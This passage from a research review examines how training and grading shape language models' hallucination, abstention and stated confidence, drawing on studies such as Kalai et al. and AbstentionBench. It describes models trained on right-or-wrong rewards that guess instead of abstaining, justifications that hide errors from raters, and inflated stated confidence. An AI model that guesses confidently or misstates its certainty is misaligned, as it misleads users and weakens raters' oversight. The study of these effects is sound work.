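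Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, looked at which training stage makes errors harder to spot. They measured *error verifiability*, which is how well a written justification helps a rater tell whether an answer is right. Three language models acted as raters and judged each answer with and without its justification. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the judgement without the justification was correct. The score is the share of correct judgements with the justification, averaged equally across the four groups, and random judgement would score 0.5.

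Post-training substantially raised the accuracy of Tulu 3.1 8B and Olmo 2 7B, by as much as 56 points on GSM8K, but changed verifiability little. On GSM8K, verifiability peaked after SFT and fell after DPO, mainly for wrong answers. After seeing Tulu's justifications, raters rejected 72% of the SFT model's wrong answers that they had accepted without them, compared with 60% for the DPO model. Zhu, Truong and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the justifications for wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues to the errors.

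That explanation fits the findings of Wen and colleagues, but the evidence for it is weaker. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so an accurate model leaves few wrong answers to analyse. These errors may also be on harder questions, where mistakes are more difficult to notice, although grouping the answers by the first judgement partly accounts for this. In a small check, 19 students judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly without seeing a justification and 80.9% with one. The language-model raters agreed moderately well with the students when both saw the justifications.

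Adding hedges did little to make errors easier to detect. The researchers ranked answers by model confidence and rewrote the justifications of the least confident ones to sound uncertain. The gain in verifiability was usually below 0.02, and the best policy was often to hedge every answer or none, because the confidence measures didn't identify the wrong answers well enough.

Rewriting helped more when it added information. For mathematics, a model compared each answer with other sampled answers and pointed out inconsistencies, which raised verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, the same comparison gave no consistent benefit, but marking claims that a stronger model had checked and found doubtful raised verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09.

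## Rewards for correct answers, and why they encourage guessing

When an automatic check replaces the rater, a confident tone or persuasive argument no longer earns a higher reward. But the check usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

### The arithmetic of guessing

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p*. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so its expected reward is about 1/365, compared with 0 for abstaining.

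In reinforcement learning, this difference directly lowers the probability of abstaining. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The group-based algorithm that the Olmo team used subtracts the average reward, 0.125, from each answer's reward, so the right answer gets 0.875 and each of the other seven gets −0.125. Training therefore penalizes "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If none of the eight answers is right, the algorithm discards the group, so training never directly discourages abstention on questions the model always fails. Any tendency to guess on those questions has to generalize from questions where guessing sometimes worked.

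Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a penalty that changes this calculation. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

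| Threshold *t* (penalty) | Expected score at 10% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 (1) | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 (3) | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 (9) | −8 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

Unlike the Brier score, this rule depends only on whether confidence is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a model should answer whether it is 76% or 99% sure. Repeating the question with different thresholds gives more information about the model's confidence, because it should switch from answering to abstaining when *t* passes that level. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration*, and a tester can measure it without asking for a percentage.

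OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, shows how much the scoring rule matters. On SimpleQA, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but only 24% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would average −0.51 per question and GPT-5-thinking-mini −0.04. Even GPT-5-thinking-mini would have scored slightly higher by never answering, though neither model was told of any penalty.

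### Where the errors come from

A scoring rule can only explain why models guess when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues also try to explain why pre-training leaves them with false answers to give, even if every training text is true. Their argument compares writing a valid text with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Any language model can do the easier task if we accept every text to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible erroneous texts. The test for this classifier consists half of valid texts and half of random errors. The theorem, in its simplest form, is

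$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |*V*| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their probability in the training distribution.

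Suppose, for example, that a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. It is wrong about all the valid examples and none of the errors, so err_iiv is one half. No text passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

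To estimate how often this happens, the researchers use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays a user might ask for are probably missing from the data, and a base model should get at least 20% wrong. Capital cities appear many times, so errors about them are rare. Some other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

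The bound is informative only when δ is small. Pre-training keeps δ small because, as explained earlier for calibration, rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss if δ were large. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it fits the training text badly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here refers to how well the model's output fits its training text, which δ measures. A chat model that abstains far more often than people do in writing has a large δ, but the confidence it reports in its remaining answers can still match their accuracy.

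The theorem assumes error-free training data, and the estimate from single mentions also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so the 20% is an illustration rather than a forecast for any real model. *Incentives or Ontology* (2025) makes a more basic objection, arguing that hallucination is a structural consequence of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. On this view, incentives change only the surface form of hallucination, and eliminating it requires a component outside the language model.

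The theorem is no reason to blame transformers in particular, since the same bound applies to any model that fits the text equally well. Kalai and colleagues also deny that hallucination is inevitable after pre-training. Their counterexample is a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. That system is a language interface with outside components, close to what *Incentives or Ontology* recommends. It proves that a system can avoid false answers, but not that better incentives could get a general-purpose model to do the same. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position in between, that fundamental limits guarantee some hallucination and grading amplifies it. In any case, whether a model answers or abstains matters a great deal to users, because abstention accounts for most of the difference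 between an error rate of 75% and one of 26%.

### Grading as the reason errors persist

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute its limited success to how developers measure progress. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (coding) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and checkpoints, so a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh these benchmarks.

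The arithmetic is correct, but the claim that this grading causes models to guess is less certain. The arithmetic shows only how a test-taker should answer to maximise its score, and neither version of the paper compares models trained under different grading rules. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and its release of GPT-5-thinking-mini shows that a developer can accept slightly lower accuracy for far fewer errors. Reward models that penalise hedges would also favour guessing, even if every benchmark gave credit for abstention.

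The 2026 version adds an experiment on selection. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard in which the model wrote two independent answers and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

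Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question, which they call an *open rubric*, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They report that the safeguard now improved every model's score at every penalty. At zero penalty, however, the safeguard no longer abstained and instead selected the better of two answers, so the change of method could account for the gain.

Without the safeguard, the models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. A model also needs a good estimate of its chance of being right, and these four, among the strongest models of late 2025, were too optimistic.

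### Reinforcement learning and unanswerable questions

Grading affects behaviour much more directly when the 1-or-0 rule is itself the training reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by training two base models and two chat models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward.

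After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. In one problem, the researchers deleted the fact that a list of consecutive numbers starts at 1. The trained model assumed the list had 18 numbers and gave a definite answer.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward:

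| | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct: ordinary training → 10% unanswerable | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: ordinary training → 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems refused | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% |
| Unanswerable factual questions refused | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% |
| GSM8K problems solved | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% |
| AMC 2023 competition problems solved | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% |

Such a large effect from a small change in the data is good evidence that the reward had caused the loss of refusals. It does not establish the researchers' further claim that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also refuse many answerable ones.

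The new reward mainly teaches a model to spot unanswerable problems. Let *u* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and *p* the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Refusing earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*. If a problem clearly has an answer, *u* is zero and guessing is still the best policy, however little the model knows. If the model can't tell which problems are unanswerable, *u* is their share of the training data. When that share is 10%, the model should refuse any problem for which *p* is below about 11%, and when it is 50%, the model should refuse everything.

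That may be why accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. With half of them unanswerable, average accuracy on the mathematics tests fell from about 55% to 45% for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model. The training also rewarded refusal on some problems that were wrongly labeled unanswerable. OpenAI's o3-mini had altered the problems, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, 87% of its changes were correct.

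*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions in total, including some with false premises, some about events after the model's training, and some that lack a necessary detail. One example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and the researchers counted caveats and requests for clarification as abstaining. The model's judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

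Tests of the Tülu 3 checkpoints measured abstention after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization raised abstention for most kinds of question, but it fell sharply during SFT when the context lacked a detail needed to answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then lowered abstention. Larger models did no better. On average, Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed almost the same.

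The study's most quoted result is that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The researchers got this figure by comparing DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the chat models they were made from. Both reasoning models learned to reason by SFT on another model's written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own, so the figure is only indirect evidence about RLVR. The Tülu comparison and the experiment by Shi and colleagues test the effect of the reward directly.

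When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention without causing many unnecessary refusals. The researchers conclude that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty. But the system prompt result suggests a different problem, since a model that abstains correctly when told to must have been able to recognise at least some of the questions it should not answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this reading with evidence that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

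### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A model's token probabilities may behave differently from its written abstentions. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of training Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same pool of mathematics problems. The methods were SFT on correct solutions by a larger reasoning model, on-policy distillation from that model, and reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0.

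The paper's confidence score measures how concentrated the prediction is on a few tokens by averaging −ln *p* over the *k* most likely next tokens. With *k* = 2, an even split gives 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 2.31, because the second token is so unlikely. The score is not a probability, so it can't be compared with accuracy, and what the paper calls calibration is what this report calls discrimination.

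The researchers used the score for three decisions: predicting from the first token whether the model would solve a problem, stopping unpromising attempts partway, and choosing among finished attempts. For the last, they compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among the 10% of attempts with the highest confidence. The figures are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of vote among most confident 10% |
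|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

With reinforcement learning, the model's confidence predicted correctness worst before reasoning and best after it. The AUROC before reasoning was 0.320, which is worse than chance, so the model tended to be more confident at the start of problems it went on to fail. On MATH500, the largest of the four tests, the value was 0.255. Reversing the ranking would give 0.745, slightly better than the 0.734 of on-policy distillation. This early confidence is informative if read in reverse, although the paper describes it as uninformative. An application that took high confidence to mean an easy problem would make systematic mistakes.

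After the reinforcement-learning model settled on an approach, its confidence in right and wrong attempts diverged. A plausible reason is that rewarding a right answer raises the probability of every token that led to it, including tokens in openings that right and wrong attempts share. Only the later steps distinguish the two. By contrast, the distilled model's confidence became higher in wrong attempts than in right ones late in the reasoning.

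SFT gave the most useful confidence signal during reasoning, at least on the hardest problems. Stopping attempts when their recent confidence fell below a threshold, with the threshold set to keep 30% of the tokens, raised the SFT model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 18.8% to 26.9%. With the same budget, the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy rose only from 21.6% to 22.9%, although it reached 25.1% with 50% of the tokens. Li and colleagues could improve the results by measuring confidence only in the parts of the reasoning where it was reliable for each model. They tested one small model and only on mathematics, so the three methods could well rank differently with other models or subjects.

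### Why stated confidence can improve while abstention declines

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, report what looks like the opposite of the abstention results. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, nearly all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model had to reason about a question, assess its answer and choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Results for two of the families on factual questions show the pattern:

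| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 71.8% / 0.129 / 0.769 | 51.7% / 0.297 / 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 72.7% / 0.042 / 0.782 | 49.1% / 0.195 / 0.749 |
| GLM-4 32B | 81.4% / 0.084 / 0.675 | 64.0% / 0.246 / 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 32B (reasoning) | 82.4% / 0.029 / 0.777 | 57.0% / 0.209 / 0.721 |

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement, since on NonambigQA both reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts. The total of 36 comparisons is doubtful, however, because the tables give two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, identical figures in every column, almost certainly through a copying error. Without one of them, 30 distinct comparisons remain, and the reasoning models still do better in most of them.

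The researchers also cut the reasoning off at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on in the reasoning models, but not in the ordinary ones. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 remove detours and rejected alternatives from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, the ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing only phrases such as "I think" raised the ECE to 0.109 but improved the AUROC. The rise to 0.161 is partly a result of the edit itself, because reasoning without alternatives contains only support for one answer.

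A better test of the cause used ordinary chat models. Adding three examples of exploratory reasoning to the prompt lowered GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796, with no further training. The benefit therefore seems to come from having the written reasoning in context when the model states its confidence. Making reasoning models reason for longer did not reliably help.

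These findings are compatible with the decline in abstention because the two kinds of test require different behaviour. Yoon and colleagues required an answer and a confidence level for every question, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues asked for no confidence level and checked whether the model abstained. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, says "95%" after 60 right answers and "65%" after 40 wrong ones, and never abstains. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and an application that withheld every answer below 80% would remove all the errors. A user who sees only the answers would still get all 40 wrong ones. The reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested behaved a little like this. Even the better calibrated ones rarely stated a confidence below 55%, so they would rarely abstain if they did so only when their stated confidence was below 50%.

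The reward can produce both effects. Considering alternatives and checking steps helps a model reach right answers, so reinforcement learning strengthens these habits, which also leave written evidence of how uncertain the answer is. But the model gets no reward for using that evidence to say "I don't know". The studies also differed in their questions, since Yoon and colleagues used ones that have answers, while most of AbstentionBench's difficulty lies in ones that don't. Neither study measured both abilities in the same model, so this explanation fits the evidence but needs a direct test.

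### Calibration as a standard measure

Accuracy does not distinguish a guess from a well-founded answer, so developers need to report another measure too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that calibration should appear beside the main score of every benchmark. Under their proposal, leaderboards would add a column for it, and reviewers would treat its absence like missing details of the training setup. This would take little extra work, because the usual measures need only a confidence value and a judgement of correctness for each answer. Most benchmarks for mathematics, code and short answers already judge correctness, and testers can ask the model for its confidence. Machine translation researchers have long had methods for estimating the quality of a translation without a reference, but they seldom report how well these estimates match the model's actual performance.

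They also see a risk within research itself, where language models now grade other models' answers, write training data and select examples for further training. An overconfident model can distort a ranking when it grades answers, and it can pass its errors to the next model when it writes training data. Reinforcement learning also uses language models as graders, so their overconfidence could presumably distort the reward too.

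A calibration column would leave the incentive to guess in place, whereas the penalty proposed by Kalai and colleagues changes the main score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the two proposals compatible, and each covers a weakness of the other. A penalty with a single threshold gives little information about confidence far from that threshold, while a developer could game an ECE column by having the model report its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rate AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration, but a model that must decide which questions to leave unanswered depends on the ranking that AUROC measures. A Brier score column would be harder to game, and AUROC could be reported alongside it.

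Some leaderboards already subtract points for wrong answers, and developers can add a confidence term to the training reward. Both methods are easiest to use when an answer is clearly right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as correct in a long report or a piece of advice, or on which part of the text a confidence value should describe.

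## Stated percentages and hedges

Most people who use a chat model never see its token probabilities, only an answer and perhaps a phrase such as "90% sure" or "probably". The model predicts this phrase like any other text, and nothing in its design copies the answer's probability into it. How well the phrase matches the model's accuracy depends on what the model has learned. In pre-training text, "I'm 90% sure" describes the writer's confidence, so a model that imitates such text can give plausible percentages that have little to do with its own accuracy.

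### Teaching GPT-3 to state a probability

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, showed that a language model can learn to state calibrated confidence in its answers. They used arithmetic, where GPT-3's strengths differ so much from people's that copying human confidence would not work. They divided addition and subtraction problems into subtasks by number of digits and number format, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples to write that accuracy after its answer. If GPT-3 solved 19% of the problems in a subtask, it learned to write "Confidence: 19%" after every answer in that subtask, whether the answer was right or wrong.

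The researchers tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3 did much better on the second kind than on its training problems (a median accuracy of 65% against 21%), so good calibration required higher confidence than in training. The calibration error below is similar to ECE, but with equal numbers of answers in each bin:

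| Source of the confidence | Several right answers: Brier score / calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier score / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after fine-tuning | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.155 / 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 / 0.337 | 0.104 / 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 / 0.384 | 0.117 / 0.071 |
| The same percentage for every answer | 0.341 / 0.311 | 0.153 / 0.085 |

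Stated confidence was clearly the best measure on questions with several right answers. Token probability is at a disadvantage on these questions. If a model is asked to name a prime below 208, for example, each of the 46 right answers may get only a small probability, even if the model is certain to name a prime. But on multiplication and division, stated confidence was the worst of the four measures and did no better than giving the same percentage every time.

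In another version, GPT-3 chose one of five words instead of a number. The names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better as labels than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". The fine-tuned model had evidently learned which label goes with which kind of problem, without help from the words' ordinary meanings.

Because the labels were accuracies for whole subtasks, GPT-3 might have learned only which problems look hard. To test this, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, the simple model had a Brier score of 0.177, against 0.127 for GPT-3 in the same comparison. On questions with several right answers, the scores were close, at 0.297 and 0.290, so surface features could explain a good part of GPT-3's performance there. But GPT-3 was nearly as well calibrated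 without fine-tuning when its prompt contained 50 examples. Fifty examples could hardly teach it how hard every kind of problem is, which suggests that it had already learned some of what it needed in pre-training.

### Asking chat models for a number

Chat models can state fairly well calibrated confidence without any such training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five of them for a short answer and the probability that it was right. Later papers often cite the result as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated than token confidence. But most of the models did not reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from agreement among ten samples, which is sampling confidence. Each cell below gives the ECE of sampling confidence, then of stated confidence, then of stated confidence when the model had to list four guesses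 with a probability for each:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
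| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons with one guess and in 14 with four guesses. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology studies in which people became less overconfident when they considered how they might be wrong. Listing alternatives also makes it harder to give one answer 95%, since the others need some probability too.

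Stated confidence had a smaller advantage in other respects. Claude 1's stated confidence was worse than agreement among samples at ranking its answers on all three datasets. Stated confidence also depended on the prompt format. GPT-3.5's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.131 when it gave its answer first and its confidence in a second message, compared with 0.068 when it gave both in one message.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models on eight datasets, including arithmetic, law and ethics, and reached a less favourable conclusion. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18, but its average AUROC was only 0.627. The two papers' results are consistent if a model states high confidence almost regardless of the question. That confidence is close to the model's actual accuracy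 on trivia it mostly knows, but far too high on TruthfulQA or a law exam.

In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 reasoned step by step, solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among sampled answers separated them much better. On the same benchmark, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, compared with 0.927 for agreement among five answers. The average gain over five datasets was smaller, from 0.564 to 0.730.

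Newer models still tend to state high confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics questions from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was high even for wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people talk about confidence. Reward models' preference for high confidence scores would also raise the stated percentages.

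A stated percentage also depends partly on chance. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to state calibrated confidence. Even for one fixed answer, the model assigned substantial probability to several different percentages, and it stated different percentages when it worded the same answer differently. A user who asks twice may therefore get the same answer with a different confidence.

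### Scoring one answer or every option

The results of Tian and colleagues seem to conflict with the finding that post-training makes stated confidence worse, partly because the studies made different comparisons. Tian and colleagues compared two measures within the same chat models, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions. A chat model's stated confidence could be better calibrated than its sampling confidence but worse calibrated than the base model's stated confidence.

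That does not explain why stated percentages had an ECE of about 0.6 in the newer study, compared with 0.02 to 0.44 for a single guess in the older one. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer that the model chose, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored its ratings of all four options. Suppose a model states 90% for its preferred option and is right 80% of the time. Judged on that option alone, it is off by 0.10. If it also states 60% for each of the other three, which are right 6.7% of the time on average, it is off by 0.53 on those. Over all the options its ECE is

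$$0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.53 \approx 0.43.$$

The two scores measure different abilities. The first is closer to everyday use, because users usually ask about the answer the model gave. The second measures whether the model would express doubt about a wrong answer if it had given one. Neither study calculated both scores from the same ratings, so it is unclear how much of the difference between their results comes from the scoring and how much from the models and questions.

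### How the network arrives at a number

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether Gemma 3 27B assesses its confidence in an answer as it reads the answer or only when the prompt asks for a rating. They took the activation at the line break after an answer the model had rated as uncertain and inserted it at the line break after a confident answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed, and the reverse swap raised it. The request for a rating came after the line break, so the model must have assessed the answer before it reached the request.

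The researchers then blocked the flow of information between positions. When they cut the direct path from the question and answer to the position that produces the number, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When they cut the path from the line break, up to 21% changed. This suggests that the model retrieves an earlier assessment. However, the line-break effect appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer one, the information apparently reached the number through the words in between, so the line break is one of several routes.

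The same study found that changing the activation just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. The ratings also contain information that the token probabilities lack, so the researchers conclude that the model makes a separate and richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the ratings were slightly worse than the average token probability at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

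Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that make stated confidence too high. They asked 3-billion-parameter chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 for a confidence between 0 and 99, then replaced the models' wrong answers with the correct ones. In some cases the stated confidence fell, meaning the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one. The researchers analysed these cases and found that a small set of connections, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the bias toward high numbers. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of it.

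Zhao and colleagues then intervened on ten of the components involved. One method replaced each component's output with an average that was the same for every question. On PopQA, this lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. But a model that is right 20% of the time and writes "20%" after every answer has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, so the intervention may have done little more than lower all the stated percentages to the average accuracy. A gentler method, which shifted the outputs without replacing them, had a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). It probably preserved more of the difference between likely and unlikely answers.

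### Faithful hedging

Words such as "probably" are harder to score than percentages. One approach compares them with how much the model's answers vary across repeated samples, instead of with the correct answer. Hedging is *faithful* if the model sounds certain when its samples agree and doubtful when they contradict one another. Faithful hedging does not guarantee calibration, because a model that makes the same mistake in every sample should, by this standard, sound certain of it.

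Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the faithfulness of a single claim as

$$1 - |d - c|.$$

Here *d* is the claim's decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to it from the wording alone, and *c* is the share of 20 further samples that do not contradict it. If 12 of the 20 do not contradict a birth year of 1961, *c* is 0.6. "He was born in 1961" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6. If readers take "He was probably born in 1961" to mean 70%, that sentence has a decisiveness of 0.7 and scores 0.9. The researchers used a language model to judge both quantities, after checking its judgements against people's.

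To compare models, they averaged the scores so that every level of *c* from 0 to 1 had equal weight. On this scale, a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Without instructions about uncertainty, five models from the GPT and Gemini families never hedged, so they scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA to 0.70, the best result in the study, but adding worked examples to the instruction lowered it to 0.53. Even in the best cases, hedges were only weakly related to disagreement among samples. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and sounded certain about some that varied between samples.

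The scale has a flaw that matters for interpreting these scores. Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores the model's confidence, but this is not true of every such strategy. If decisiveness is always *d*, the average score is

$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2},$$

which is 0.5 at *d* = 1 but 0.75 at *d* = 0.5. A model that called every answer a coin toss would beat every model in the study, although its hedges would carry no information. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, still below that constant hedge. A higher score could come from better hedging or just from more of it, so the correlation between wording and variability is the safer guide.

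A model might also use hedges consistently but with its own meanings. If "perhaps" always accompanied answers on which 90% of samples agree, a user could learn to read it that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase, they calculated the average sampling confidence of the sentences that contained it, and then checked whether that average also held for new questions:

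| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread between phrases | Rank correlation between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
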